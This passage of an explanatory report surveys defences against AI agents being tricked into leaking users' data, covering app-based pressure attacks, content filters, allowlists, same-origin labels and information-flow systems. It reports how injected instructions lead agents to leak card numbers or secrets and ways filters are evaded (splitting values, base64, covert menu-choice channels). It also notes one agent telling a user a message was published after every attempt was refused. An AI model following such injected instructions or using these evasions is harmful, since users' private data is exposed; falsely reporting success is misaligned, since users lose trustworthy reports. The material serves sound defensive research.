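- **Retyping:** the agent reads the data in one app and types it into another.
- **Sharing:** the agent uses the phone's share or copy function. This can pass on details that the agent never read.
- **Granting permission:** the agent taps "Allow", and the malicious app then reads the data itself, possibly long after the task is over.

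The researchers built malicious apps for Android, iOS and HarmonyOS that withheld the result of a task until they received the data. They tested nine agents and five models on 83 scenarios. The apps obtained the data in 94.44% of 14,650 trials. Even with the most resistant model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the apps succeeded 81.77% of the time. In more than half of the trials where the apps failed, the agent got stuck or ran out of steps rather than refusing.

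The attack succeeded partly because the app pressured the agent. In a follow-up on cases where the attack had worked, its success rate fell to about 52% when the agent could skip the app's demand and still finish the task.

The researchers also tested defences with one of the agents and all five models, in 415 trials per defence. The table shows how often the malicious app still obtained the data.

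| Defence | Retyping | Sharing | Granting permission | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 93.33% | 94.71% | 94.22% |
| General security guidance in the agent's standing instructions | 91.82% | 94.07% | 94.12% | 93.49% |
| User forbids new permissions and data from other apps | 76.36% | 73.33% | 14.71% | 50.12% |
| Check that each action fits the task | 94.55% | 93.33% | 44.12% | 73.49% |
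| Check on which data transfers the task permits | 80.00% | 81.48% | 44.12% | 65.78% |

A check on whether actions fit the task did nothing to stop retyping or sharing. The app had presented the card number as a requirement for the refund, so typing it in looked like part of the task. The check on data transfers, which is closer to a submission filter, still let through about four in five retyping and sharing attempts.

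In tests with one model and nine agents, hiding the source app's screen from the agent stopped every attempt on HarmonyOS and more than half on Android, but none on iOS. Hiding the screen also prevents the agent from doing legitimate work with the hidden data.

A filter in the browser would miss all three routes because the data moves between apps, not through a web form. A network proxy might catch the shopping app later sending the card number to its own server, but nothing in that request would show that an agent had supplied the number. To cover these routes, a filter on a phone would have to treat typing into another app, sharing and granting permission as submissions. Wu, Peng and colleagues recommend that a trusted part of the system check the source, recipient and contents before data passes between apps. The filter would also have to follow the data when the agent copies or rewords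 it, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

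## Can a rule based on content and destination recognise a harmful submission?

Suppose every submission passes through the filter. The simplest rule it could apply checks whether the payload contains critical data and whether that data may go to that destination. Ordinary code can check both, and browser extensions have run versions of this rule since 2004.

### The basic rule

The filter needs a list of the user's critical values and, for each one, the destinations that may receive it. The agent's profile already holds most of the values. The filter then takes four steps:

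1. **Normalise the payload.** Browsers encode some characters when they send a form, so the filter decodes them. It also removes spaces and hyphens from numbers.
2. **Find critical data.** The filter looks for strings that fit a known pattern or equal a value on the list.
3. **Look up the destination.** For each critical value in the payload, the filter checks whether the list names the receiving server.
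4. **Decide.** If the server may receive every critical value in the payload, the submission goes out. Otherwise the filter blocks it or asks the user.

Card numbers have the most useful pattern, because their last digit is a checksum. The filter doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If the card number is valid, the total is divisible by 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that developers use for testing, the total is 30. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so a long order number can cause a false alarm.

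Other critical data is harder to find by pattern. A Social Security number is just nine digits, a one-time code looks like many other short numbers, and a password can be almost anything. Matching against stored values is more precise, but a filter that does this finds only the values it has stored, so it would have to record a one-time code on arrival to catch it later.

Here is the refund form with made-up values. The customer has a real account at shop.example and a bank account at bank.example. The form sends its data to refund-desk.example.

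| Field | As sent | After normalising | Match | May go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | Ana+Ruiz | Ana Ruiz | None | Anywhere |
| email | ana%40mail.example | ana@mail.example | None | Anywhere |
| card | 4111+1111+1111+1111 | 4111111111111111 | Card number | shop.example |
| ssn | 123-45-6789 | 123456789 | Social Security number | bank.example |

The filter blocks the submission because the scammer's server isn't allowed to receive either the card number or the Social Security number. If the same payload were going to shop.example, the filter would allow the card number but still block the Social Security number. Renaming the "ssn" field to "reference" wouldn't get the number through, because the filter compares values and ignores labels.

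The filter blocks the submission without any evidence that the page is a scam, so it would also block one to an honest payment company that the customer had never used.

### SpoofGuard and AntiPhish

Researchers first built such checks to protect people. *Client-side defense against web-based identity theft* (Chou, Ledesma and colleagues, 2004) describes SpoofGuard, an Internet Explorer extension that scored each page for signs of fraud, such as a misspelt address or another company's logo. When the user submitted a form, the extension also compared the data with passwords the user had entered elsewhere.

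Sending an eBay password to a different site raised SpoofGuard's score, and an eBay logo on that site raised it much further. If the score passed a threshold the user had chosen, SpoofGuard held the submission and let the user decide whether to continue.

SpoofGuard stored the passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that are hard to reverse. (This works for a strong password but not for a Social Security number, because a computer can quickly hash all one billion nine-digit numbers and look for a match.)

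Chou and colleagues tested SpoofGuard on 14 real scam pages obtained from the US Secret Service, and it warned about all 14. They had first entered a mock username and password at the real eBay, so SpoofGuard had a login to compare later entries with. In everyday use, it sometimes raised false alarms when they first logged in to an honest site, reused a password for a new account, or dealt with a company that outsourced part of its website to another domain.

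*Phinding Phish*, by Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, later tested ten anti-phishing toolbars and found that SpoofGuard caught fraudulent sites very well but also flagged a large fraction of legitimate ones. This result covers SpoofGuard's whole scoring system, so it doesn't show how the password comparison would have performed alone.

Kirda and Kruegel (2005), in *Protecting Users Against Phishing Attacks with AntiPhish*, replaced the scoring with a Firefox extension that recorded each password and the domain where the user had first entered it. If the user typed that password on any other domain, AntiPhish raised an alert and sent the user to a page about phishing, however convincing the scam looked.

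AntiPhish checked each keystroke and switched off the page's scripts whenever the cursor was in a text box, to stop them from sending data during typing. Switching off scripts this way would break many modern pages, but a browser could still check the value before the page receives it.

Kirda and Kruegel also discuss PwdHash, which turned the user's password into a different one for each domain, so a scam site received a useless version. They point out that this can't protect a card number or Social Security number, because an honest recipient needs the real one.

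### Credentials tied to one site

A password manager uses the same list to withhold a password until the user reaches the right site, rather than to search outgoing data for it. 1Password's *Princeton’s CITP Research* gives the example of a password for paypal.com, which the manager won't fill in at paypal.evil.com because the domains don't match.

An agent that never holds the password can't be manipulated into typing it into the wrong box, encoding it or describing it in other words. No search of the payload can offer this protection.

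Vendors have started building products on this idea. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) announced a 1Password service for agents that run on Browserbase. A version for Claude followed in July 2026. When Claude needs to log in, it sends a request, which the user approves in the 1Password app. The browser extension then fills in and submits the login form while Claude stops reading the page. According to 1Password, the extension fills in a login only on a page that matches the websites saved with it. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude resumes reading the page.

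The protection depends on the saved address being right. If the correct login doesn't appear, 1Password's instructions suggest checking the saved address and updating it to match the sign-in page. That is sensible advice when a shop has moved its login page, but a user on a fake page could follow it too.

This product wouldn't help with the refund form. MacRumors (2026) reported at launch that it supported logins and one-time codes but not credit cards or identities. A login belongs to one site, while people use the same card at many shops. 1Password's ordinary autofill for people handles cards and identities, but the company warns in its security notes that these items may be more vulnerable because they are not tied to specific domains. The extension always asks before filling in a card. By default it doesn't ask before filling in identity details, and it can fill some hidden identity fields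 if a similar field is visible.

Browser Use, a toolkit for building browser agents, lets developers give any secret an alias and list the hosts where the agent may enter it. The agent refers to the alias, and the software types the real value. If the customer's card number had the alias "card" and its list contained only shop.example, the software would not type the number on the fake refund page.

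Browser Use checks the address of the frame (a page embedded in another page) that contains the field. Many shops embed a payment company's card fields this way, so the developer has to list that company as well. The check covers where the agent types the secret but not where the form then sends it. Browser Use's documentation also warns that once the value is typed, the page and an agent with access to the browser can read it.

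Bitwarden, another password manager, announced a toolkit for developers in March 2026, then at an early alpha stage. Copes explains in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* that the toolkit gives the approved credential to a program instead of filling in the page. The program must then avoid passing the credential to the model, and would need its own check on the destination.

### Allowlists and blocklists

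The basic rule uses an allowlist, which permits a value to be sent only to listed destinations. A blocklist lists known bad destinations and lets everything else through.

An allowlist can block a scam site on its first day, but it also blocks honest sites that nobody has added yet. The list can start from a customer's past purchases, but those don't include a new shop, or the payment company an old shop switched to last week. Chrome's site limits, described earlier, deal with this by having a model draw up a new list for each task.

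Blocklists rarely block honest sites, but they miss most new scams. The best recent figures come from *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system of the same name. The system investigates a website by clicking through its pages, filling in forms with fictitious details and checking its claims against other sources. The researchers ran it on newly certified domains from 1 to 28 October 2026. It investigated 552,809 working websites and flagged 4,054, of which the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams.

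They then checked whether four widely used protection systems already flagged these sites.

| Protection system | All scam sites | Credential phishing | Other scams | All scam sites after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 44.1% | 7.9% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 41.6% | 7.3% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 36.8% | 9.7% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% | 46.1% |
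| At least one of the four | 27.5% | 61.2% | 17.4% | Not reported |

Even a filter that combined all four systems would have let submissions through to nearly three quarters of these sites. The systems covered a much larger share of the 934 sites that tried to steal login details than of the 3,108 others, which included fake shops, loan scams and fraudulent investments. Kaur and colleagues suggest that automated defences have concentrated on credential phishing.

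Coverage rose over the following week, but the researchers had reported every site to all four companies as soon as they confirmed it. The companies acknowledged that these reports helped them identify 412 of the sites. Coverage of unreported sites would probably have risen less.

The sample contains only scams that ReDence found, and most were probably very new. This makes it a hard test for a blocklist, but scam sites deceive many of their victims while the sites are new. Kirda and Kruegel described this "window of vulnerability" in 2005.

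A filter could investigate an unfamiliar destination on the spot instead of looking it up. ReDence, which Kaur and colleagues built to help analysts report scams, missed 31 of 1,551 scam sites in a test set and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 honest ones. It took a median of 43.8 seconds per site, which might be acceptable before sending a Social Security number but not before every purchase. The team didn't test it as a submission filter. ReDence also relies on a model's judgement, so a scammer could design a site to mislead it.

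### An approved destination can receive the wrong data

Even a perfect list of honest destinations would not stop every harmful submission. For example, the comment planted on the shop's genuine refund page tells the agent to post the card number publicly at shop.example. The basic rule allows this because shop.example is permitted to receive the number.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (November 2026) tested this kind of failure with a programming agent. In a typical attack, the user asked for a short status note, and an instruction in a project file required an "environment fingerprint" with every note. To supply it, the agent had to send the contents of a secrets file to a service it was allowed to use for ordinary reports.

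The researchers compared five configurations of the guard and sandbox described earlier:

1. **No control.** The agent could write files and send requests freely.
2. **Guard only.** For a web request, the guard checked the name of the receiving service but not the contents.
3. **Sandbox only.** The agent ran in a container with no network access and couldn't change protected files.
4. **Guard and sandbox, with a mediator.** A program outside the sandbox sent the requests that the guard had approved.
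5. **Guard, sandbox and mediator, with a line check.** The mediator also refused any request that contained a complete line from the secrets file.

An attack counted as harmful if the planted secret reached a server, the agent contacted an unapproved server, or a protected file changed. The researchers measured this from the data that arrived and the files that remained, not from the controls' own logs. The pilot had 110 runs and the larger test had 300.

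| Configuration | Harmful attacks, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attacks, larger test | Ordinary tasks completed, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
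| With the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox stopped every attack, but it also stopped every ordinary task that had to send something. The mediator allowed those tasks, but secrets could leave by the same route. In both tests, all the harm that remained with the mediator came from secrets sent to the approved service, and the paper concludes that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent to it.

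The line check was a big improvement and did not make any ordinary tasks fail. It failed twice in the larger test, both times on the same task. The secrets file had a label, an equals sign and the secret on one line, but the agent sent the secret without the label. The check searched for the complete line, so it found no match. Searching for the secret alone would have caught this.

For the refund page, a list entry that allows the card number to go to shop.example is too broad. The entry would have to allow the number only in the payment field of that site's checkout page. CELLMATE's site maps, described earlier, contain some of the information needed for such an entry.

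These were small tests. The researchers wrote all the tasks, which were all programming jobs, and ran each only twice per configuration. Every run used the same eight-billion-parameter model, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defences. By the paper's calculation, zero harmful runs out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% on tasks like these. The results are better evidence that the gap exists than of how often attackers could use it.

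### Why matching misses data

Matching works only if the data leaves in a form that the filter expects. An attacker has several ways to change it.

**Splitting it.** Chou and colleagues noted in 2004 that a scam page could defeat SpoofGuard by replacing the password box with two adjacent boxes that looked like one. A filter could search for fragments of a value, but short fragments turn up by chance. A nine-digit Social Security number contains seven three-digit fragments and a 16-digit card number contains 14. A random ten-digit phone number has eight places where one of those 21 fragments could appear, so the chance of an accidental match is about

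1 − (1 − 21/1000)⁸ ≈ 16%

A filter that blocked any form containing three consecutive digits of a sensitive number would stop roughly one legitimate form in six because the phone number alone happened to match. Requiring six digits would almost eliminate these accidental matches, but an attacker could then ask for five digits at a time.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* includes a further 72 runs, in some of which the agent was told to send the secrets file in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Both of these attacks got past the line check. Across all configurations, the researchers' leak detector missed three of the eight encoded leaks, and they found those three only by decoding the messages afterwards.

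In a separate test, the researchers used an existing guard called SafeAgents, which combines a scanner with a model that judges suspicious requests. When a mediator sent the requests, both encoded attacks delivered the complete secrets file, and the scanner never referred either attack to the judging model.

A filter can decode base64 during normalisation, but the attacker can use another encoding, apply base64 twice, or tell the agent to reverse the digits. A check during typing can still catch the original value if a script on the page does the encoding, but not if the agent encodes the value before typing it.

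A rule that looks for specific strings can miss sensitive data that the agent has paraphrased. No list of strings covers every way to say that a customer is ill or short of money. Passwords and card numbers are easier to protect because the recipient needs every character, but an agent can still write the digits as words or hide them in a sentence.

These tricks take some effort, and attackers on today's scam sites seldom need them. The agents in the tests described earlier usually typed the real value into an ordinary text box, where even simple matching would find it. If filters became common, attackers would have more reason to use these tricks.

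### The confinement problem

Better normalisation can't close this gap completely, for a reason given in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). The paper considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote, and who wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the owner must at least receive a bill for the service, and the program can encode data in the bill.

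Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would limit the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). Reducing it to zero takes much stronger measures. The program can also use covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. For example, it can slow the computer down in a pattern that the owner can observe. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in even a moderately complex system.

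An agent that has read an attacker's instructions is in a similar position to the program, and the submission corresponds to the bill. Tens of bits are enough to do serious harm, since a nine-digit number takes only 30. Suppose a page has six menus with 32 options each, for things like shoe size and delivery region. The number of possible combinations is

32⁶ = 1,073,741,824

If a form's menus allow more than one billion combinations, there are enough to represent every nine-digit number, so an attacker could assign each Social Security number its own combination and tell the agent which options to choose. The payload would contain choices such as a shoe size and a region, and nothing that resembles critical data. A content filter could stop this only by refusing harmless menu choices.

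This is an unlikely way to rob a shopper because the agent would have to follow the attacker's scheme exactly, but it shows why a filter's developers can't promise that nothing will leak. Any choice that an attacker can influence and then observe carries some information. Lampson's easier alternative is to accept some leakage and limit how much each channel can carry.

### Listing the permitted payloads

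Lampson also proposed a complete solution, called masking, in which the customer determines everything the program sends out, so the program has no choices in which to hide data. For a submission filter, this means allowing only payloads on a list, so the filter doesn't have to recognise a secret in any of its forms.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* tested a small version of this rule. The agent had to publish a status message and a base64 copy of a fixed public text. The attack replaced the public text with the secrets file. In the first experiment, the rule accepted only four exact messages at one address.

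| Rule | Attacks that leaked the secret | Ordinary messages delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator with no payload rule | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Exact rule | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Normalised rule | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The exact rule blocked the attacks, but it also blocked the honest messages, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n, the usual notation for a line break, where the rule required a real line break. After all four refusals, the agent told the user that it had published the message.

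The researchers then wrote a normalised rule, which works as follows:

1. Check that the request has exactly the expected parts and is going to the one permitted address.
2. Convert the different ways of writing a line break into one.
3. Allow the message if it is just "status=ok".
4. Otherwise, require that line to be followed by an attestation, which is the encoded text. Remove any spaces and line breaks from the attestation and decode it.
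5. Allow the message only if the decoded text is identical to the public text.

This rule blocked both attacks and delivered both honest messages. The evidence is thin, because there were only four runs and the researchers wrote the rule after seeing how the exact version had failed. But the paper also proves, regardless of the number of runs, that the rule accepts only the status line, alone or with an encoding of the public text.

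The agent may still be able to hide a small amount of data in the placement of line breaks inside the encoded text, because the rule ignores them. This would only work if the mediator forwards the agent's version, so the mediator could prevent it by sending a standard copy of the message instead.

A refund is predictable enough for a rule of this kind. The filter could require this payload:

| Part of the submission | Permitted value |
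|---|---|
| Destination | The refund address at shop.example |
| Name and email | The values in the customer's profile |
| Order number | The number in the shop's confirmation email |
| Reason for return | One of the shop's six menu options |
| Any other field | None |

The rule rejects the fake form because of its destination. If the shop's real page had hidden fields for a card number and a Social Security number, the rule would reject the submission at its last line, even if the agent had encoded both numbers. The agent can freely choose only the reason for the return, which can carry less than three bits of information.

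Many real forms contain a hidden token, a random value that the site uses to confirm that the form came from its own page. The token changes every time, so nobody can list it in advance. A filter in the browser could accept the token if it still matched the value the site supplied, because sending a site its own data reveals nothing new.

Someone also has to write a rule for each form, which is the harder problem. A company whose agent files the same report every day can do this once. A shopper's agent constantly encounters new forms, and if a model wrote the rules from the page, a scammer could influence them by adding a Social Security number field. Shops could publish the rules, as in CELLMATE, but the customer's software would still have to identify the real shop.

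A list of permitted payloads also doesn't work for free text. If the customer asks the agent to write to the shop about a damaged shoe, nobody can list every acceptable message. The filter can still search the message for the card number, but matching can miss a disguised copy. To catch one, the filter would need to track the data from before the agent rewrote it, for example with origin labels that record where each piece came from.

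## Can a filter decide by where the data came from?

A card number written out in words no longer matches the stored value, but it still came from the same place. A filter could therefore label each piece of data with its origin, keep the label when the agent rewrites the data, and compare the label with the destination. The general technique is called information-flow control.

### The browser's same-origin policy

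Browsers already apply a rule like this to scripts, the programs that web pages contain. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read data only from pages that have the same origin as its own page. Two pages have the same origin if their scheme (http or https), host name and port (a number that identifies one service on a server) all match. Suppose a script runs on the shop's order page, which uses https, the host shop.example and port 443.

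| Other page | Scheme | Host | Port | Can the script read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund page | https | shop.example | 443 | Yes |
| An unencrypted copy of the refund page | http | shop.example | 80 | No |
| The shop's payment page | https | pay.shop.example | 443 | No |
| A test version of the shop | https | shop.example | 8443 | No |

This policy stops a scam page in one tab from reading the customer's bank balance in another, but the customer can still copy the balance and paste it anywhere.

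An agent can read a bank's page, keep the text in its history, and type the balance into a scam page ten minutes later. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read another site's data. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents for this reason.

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers and extensions with built-in agents in January and February 2026. The agent could read a frame from a different site than the page around it in four of them: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet.

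Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full theft on Atlas. When the user asked for a summary of a page, text on the page told the agent to include the embedded frame and type the summary into a form, which then submitted itself. The attack also worked in reverse, letting a malicious advert steal from the page that displayed it. The other three agents had similar access but did not follow the injected instructions, which the researchers had not tried to make sophisticated. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

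An agent's memory can mix information from different sites even without an attack. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven animals that a fictional Alice liked, gathered from earlier pages and conversations. A false phone number from a phishing page could resurface in the same way when the user later asks for the bank's number.

Removing the agent's access would prevent much of this, but according to the University of Washington's news item, Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser in the study, also had the most limited capabilities. The paper instead calls for browsers to keep a reliable record of where an agent's information came from.

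### SOPBench

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents carry private data from one site to another. It pairs ten kinds of source site, such as banks and pharmacies, with five sites where the agent writes something (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). The 50 pairings mostly use synthetic pages.

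In each run, the user first asked the agent to do something with private data on the source site, such as finding the card used for an order. The user then gave the agent a harmless task on the second site, where an attacker had planted a request for the same data. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

All five browsers in the test violated the policy often, especially on Google Forms. With GPT-5.4, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked data to the form in 100% of runs for nine of the ten kinds of source site, and in 81% for the tenth, a recruitment portal. On Reddit, the same browser and model leaked data in 3% to 42% of runs. Comet leaked to Google Forms in 87 of 90 runs and ChatGPT Atlas in 29 of 30, though these two had only three runs per pairing for each model.

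The difference is probably due in part to how much of the page the attacker controlled. On Google Forms the attacker wrote the whole page, while on Reddit they could only add a post or comment. People also expect to enter information in a form. The fake refund page gives the attacker both advantages.

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without an attacker. They embedded a page with private data in another site and had the user ask the agent to type a summary of everything visible into a text box. The agent included the private data every time. It leaked nothing when it visited the two sites separately and neither contained planted text.

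### How SOPGuard works

The same team built a defence called SOPGuard and added it to BrowserOS. Suppose the customer asks the agent to look up the shoe purchase on the bank's website and then fill in the refund form. SOPGuard takes four steps:

1. **Label on reading.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin. The bank statement gets the label bank.example.
2. **Carry the labels forward.** When the agent writes a reply, SOPGuard works out which stored text the reply draws on and gives it the same labels. "The customer paid sixty dollars from the account ending in 2210" also gets the label bank.example.
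3. **Compare on writing.** Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses the action.
4. **Ask the user.** A pop-up names the two origins, and the agent can continue only if the user approves.

If the agent tried to type the account number into the fake page at refund-desk.example, the customer would get a warning. They would get the same warning at the real shop, because the shop isn't the bank either.

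SOPGuard compares labels with the page on the screen, not with the server that will receive the form. If a form on the shop's page sent data to another company, SOPGuard would let the shop's own data through without a warning.

In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced violations on the benchmark to zero, with and without an attacker. A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so this result doesn't measure how well people answer the pop-up.

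SOPGuard had little effect on ordinary work. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 scored 0.328 without SOPGuard and 0.324 with it. Two other public benchmarks also showed no statistically significant difference over five runs, and the agent completed all 100 harmless tasks on SOPBench's own pages with and without SOPGuard. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer with it.

### How a label survives rewording

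The second step lets SOPGuard follow data that a search for exact values would miss. If the agent writes the account number as words or includes it in a summary, the new text still depends on the bank's page and should keep the bank's label.

But fixed code can't determine which earlier text a model used to write a sentence. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify that text, so this step is approximate. The cautious alternative is to give every reply the labels of everything the agent has read. That would never miss a source, but a customer who had visited the bank that morning would get a warning about every form they filled in that afternoon.

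Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with labels people assigned. They scored each answer by dividing the number of labels in both sets by the number in either. If a sentence drew on the bank and the shop but the model named only the bank, the score would be 1/2. With two to ten sites in the history, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955.

That is accurate, but the average combines two kinds of error. An extra label causes an unnecessary warning, while a missing one can let private data out. (A missing label does no harm if the text still has another label that triggers the warning.)

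An attacker can also target the labelling. In 100 test cases, the researchers planted text meant to convince the model that the attacker's page was the only source of what it was about to type. Handwritten attacks hardly raised the violation rate. Automatically optimised attacks raised it slightly and needed many more attempts. These are good results, but the attacker's text still reaches the model that assigns the labels, so SOPGuard isn't fully independent of whatever fooled the agent.

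### Private data can leak within one site

A rule based on origins also fails to stop the attack that plants a comment on the shop's genuine refund page, because the saved card number and the public comment box are both on shop.example.

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case. A private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard gave no warning, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SOPGuard also interrupted a harmless task, asking for approval in all 25 runs when the agent had to copy a product name from a deals site into a shopping search engine.

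SPIDES, the paper's own system, labels parts of a page instead of the whole site. The site's operator marks each part as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. The shop would mark customer comments as untrusted and make the saved card readable only by the customer and the shop. SPIDES then replaces untrusted and confidential text with placeholders such as "[var_3]". The agent can put a placeholder into a form without seeing the value. It can also reveal the value, but the value's restrictions apply to everything the agent does afterwards.

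SPIDES lets the agent send data if at least one of two conditions holds:

- No untrusted text has influenced the agent's decision.
- The destination is on the data's list of permitted readers.

The first condition must hold for clicks and submissions on sites where the user may have an account, because these actions can do more than send data. If it doesn't hold, SPIDES asks the user. On the shop's page, a planted comment would stay hidden. If the agent revealed the comment, it would need the customer's approval to post the card number.

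The researchers tested 56 attacks and pessimistically assumed that an attacker could usually dictate the model's next action once it had read their text. None succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The comparison disadvantages SOPGuard because many of these attacks stayed within one site or triggered unwanted actions, neither of which SOPGuard tries to stop. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks.

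The main obstacle is that websites would have to supply the labels. If a site is on the user's trusted list but has no labels, SPIDES treats everything on it as trusted and public. The planted comment would then count as trusted text, and the saved card number would count as data that any site may receive.

### Flowsh

Many agents also use a command shell, a text interface for running programs, reading files and contacting servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) describes a shell that tracks labels and checks every network request before it leaves.

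In Flowsh, each file and server has a label with two parts: whether its data is trusted, and who may read it. When the agent runs a command, the system works as follows:

1. **Watch the inputs.** The command runs in a sandbox. A monitor in the kernel records which files it opens, and all network traffic goes through a proxy.
2. **Combine the labels.** If any input is untrusted, the command becomes untrusted. Its permitted readers are those that may read every input.
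3. **Check each request.** The proxy sends a request only if all the inputs so far were trusted or the destination is a permitted reader. Otherwise the request stays unsent, and the agent can ask the user to approve another attempt.
4. **Label the results.** Flowsh holds back changes to files until it has checked them, then gives the changed files the command's label. The restrictions therefore still apply in later sessions.

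Flowsh treats every input as relevant instead of using a model to judge which ones mattered, so an agent can't remove a label by paraphrasing a secret, encoding it in base64 or reversing its digits.

The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings from emails, and on Terminal-Bench's 89 programming and system tasks. They compared it with a sandbox that allows everything.

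| | Lax sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed, without approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded, without approvals | 100% | 0% |

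Flowsh asked for approval less often than the lax sandbox, by a factor of 5.8 on the office tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, after the researchers made the sandbox ask about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. An ordinary lax sandbox never asks, so people who use one today would be interrupted more often with Flowsh.

A simulated user answered the requests and never approved an attack or refused legitimate work. Real users would make mistakes, although Flowsh might help them concentrate. In 39 of the 45 attack runs where the planted text reached the model, the first request was about the attack. Tasks took 17% to 34% longer than in the lax sandbox.

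### What happens on the refund form

On the fake refund page, the card number and Social Security number come from the customer's profile, not from another website. The three systems treat profile data differently.

SOPGuard creates labels only when the agent reads a web page. Its published rule gives no labels to text that doesn't depend on a labelled page. Both numbers would therefore go through without a warning, because neither would have a label that differs from refund-desk.example.

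SPIDES treats everything in the user's request as public, so any site may receive a number that the user pastes into the chat. But it can accept separate documents with their own reader lists. In the researchers' tests, only the user and the site those details were for could read each document with login details. A profile could work the same way.

**Flowsh** also treats the agent's starting instructions as public in its example configuration. But an unlabeled file is readable only by the user, and the configuration can list sites that are allowed to receive particular data.

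The result for the refund form depends on where the customer keeps the numbers.

| System | Numbers pasted into the request | Numbers in a stored profile |
|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Sent without a warning | Sent without a warning, unless the profile is itself a web page |
| SPIDES | Sent without a warning | User must approve, once the agent has revealed the form's text |
| Flowsh | Sent without a warning | User must approve |

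These outcomes follow from the published rules. Nobody has tested the three systems on this form.

The SPIDES entry has a condition because SPIDES lets confidential data go anywhere if no untrusted text has influenced the agent. The fake page isn't on the customer's trusted list, so its text starts out hidden. The agent would almost certainly have to reveal that text to learn what each box was for, and from then on the profile could go only to its permitted readers.

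Labels can replace the search for the number in the payload, but they can't determine who should be allowed to have it. A filter based on labels therefore still needs the same list as a content filter, showing which sites may receive each value in the profile.

### Labels that spread

Labels that follow data everywhere can end up restricting almost everything. Suppose the agent reads the card number, which the customer and the shop may read, and then a bank statement, which the customer and the bank may read. If the system assumes that both influence whatever the agent writes next, the permitted readers are

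{customer, shop} ∩ {customer, bank} = {customer}

The agent now needs approval to tell the shop that the shoes were size 42. That message contains nothing private, but the system can't rule out that the agent has hidden private data in it.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this label creep. They simulated systems with different numbers and arrangements of agents, and found that better design reduced label creep but couldn't eliminate it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces it to the model, because nobody has a reliable way to track labels through an LLM. The safe assumption is therefore that the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

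In Flowsh's tests, this limited the agent mainly on tasks that involved both untrusted and confidential data. Without approvals, it completed only 6 of 27 such runs, but all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data and all six that combined untrusted data with public data. With approvals, it completed 21 of those 27 runs, with about 2.5 approval requests per completed task. Filling in a stranger's form from a private profile also involves both untrusted and confidential data.

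One remedy is to keep restricted data out of the model's context, as SPIDES does with placeholders. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a way to stop an agent's own label from becoming too restrictive. This works well for forms, because the agent can put a card number in the right box without reading it. It helps less when the agent has to reason about the data. In the SPIDES tests, agents revealed a hidden value between one and three times per task on average.

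Another remedy is to estimate which inputs actually influenced the output. In tests with a small model, Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses code to track which sensitive records the agent may have read, then has a separate model compare them with the outgoing text. This can catch a paraphrase, but it relies on a model's judgement, which Flowsh avoids.

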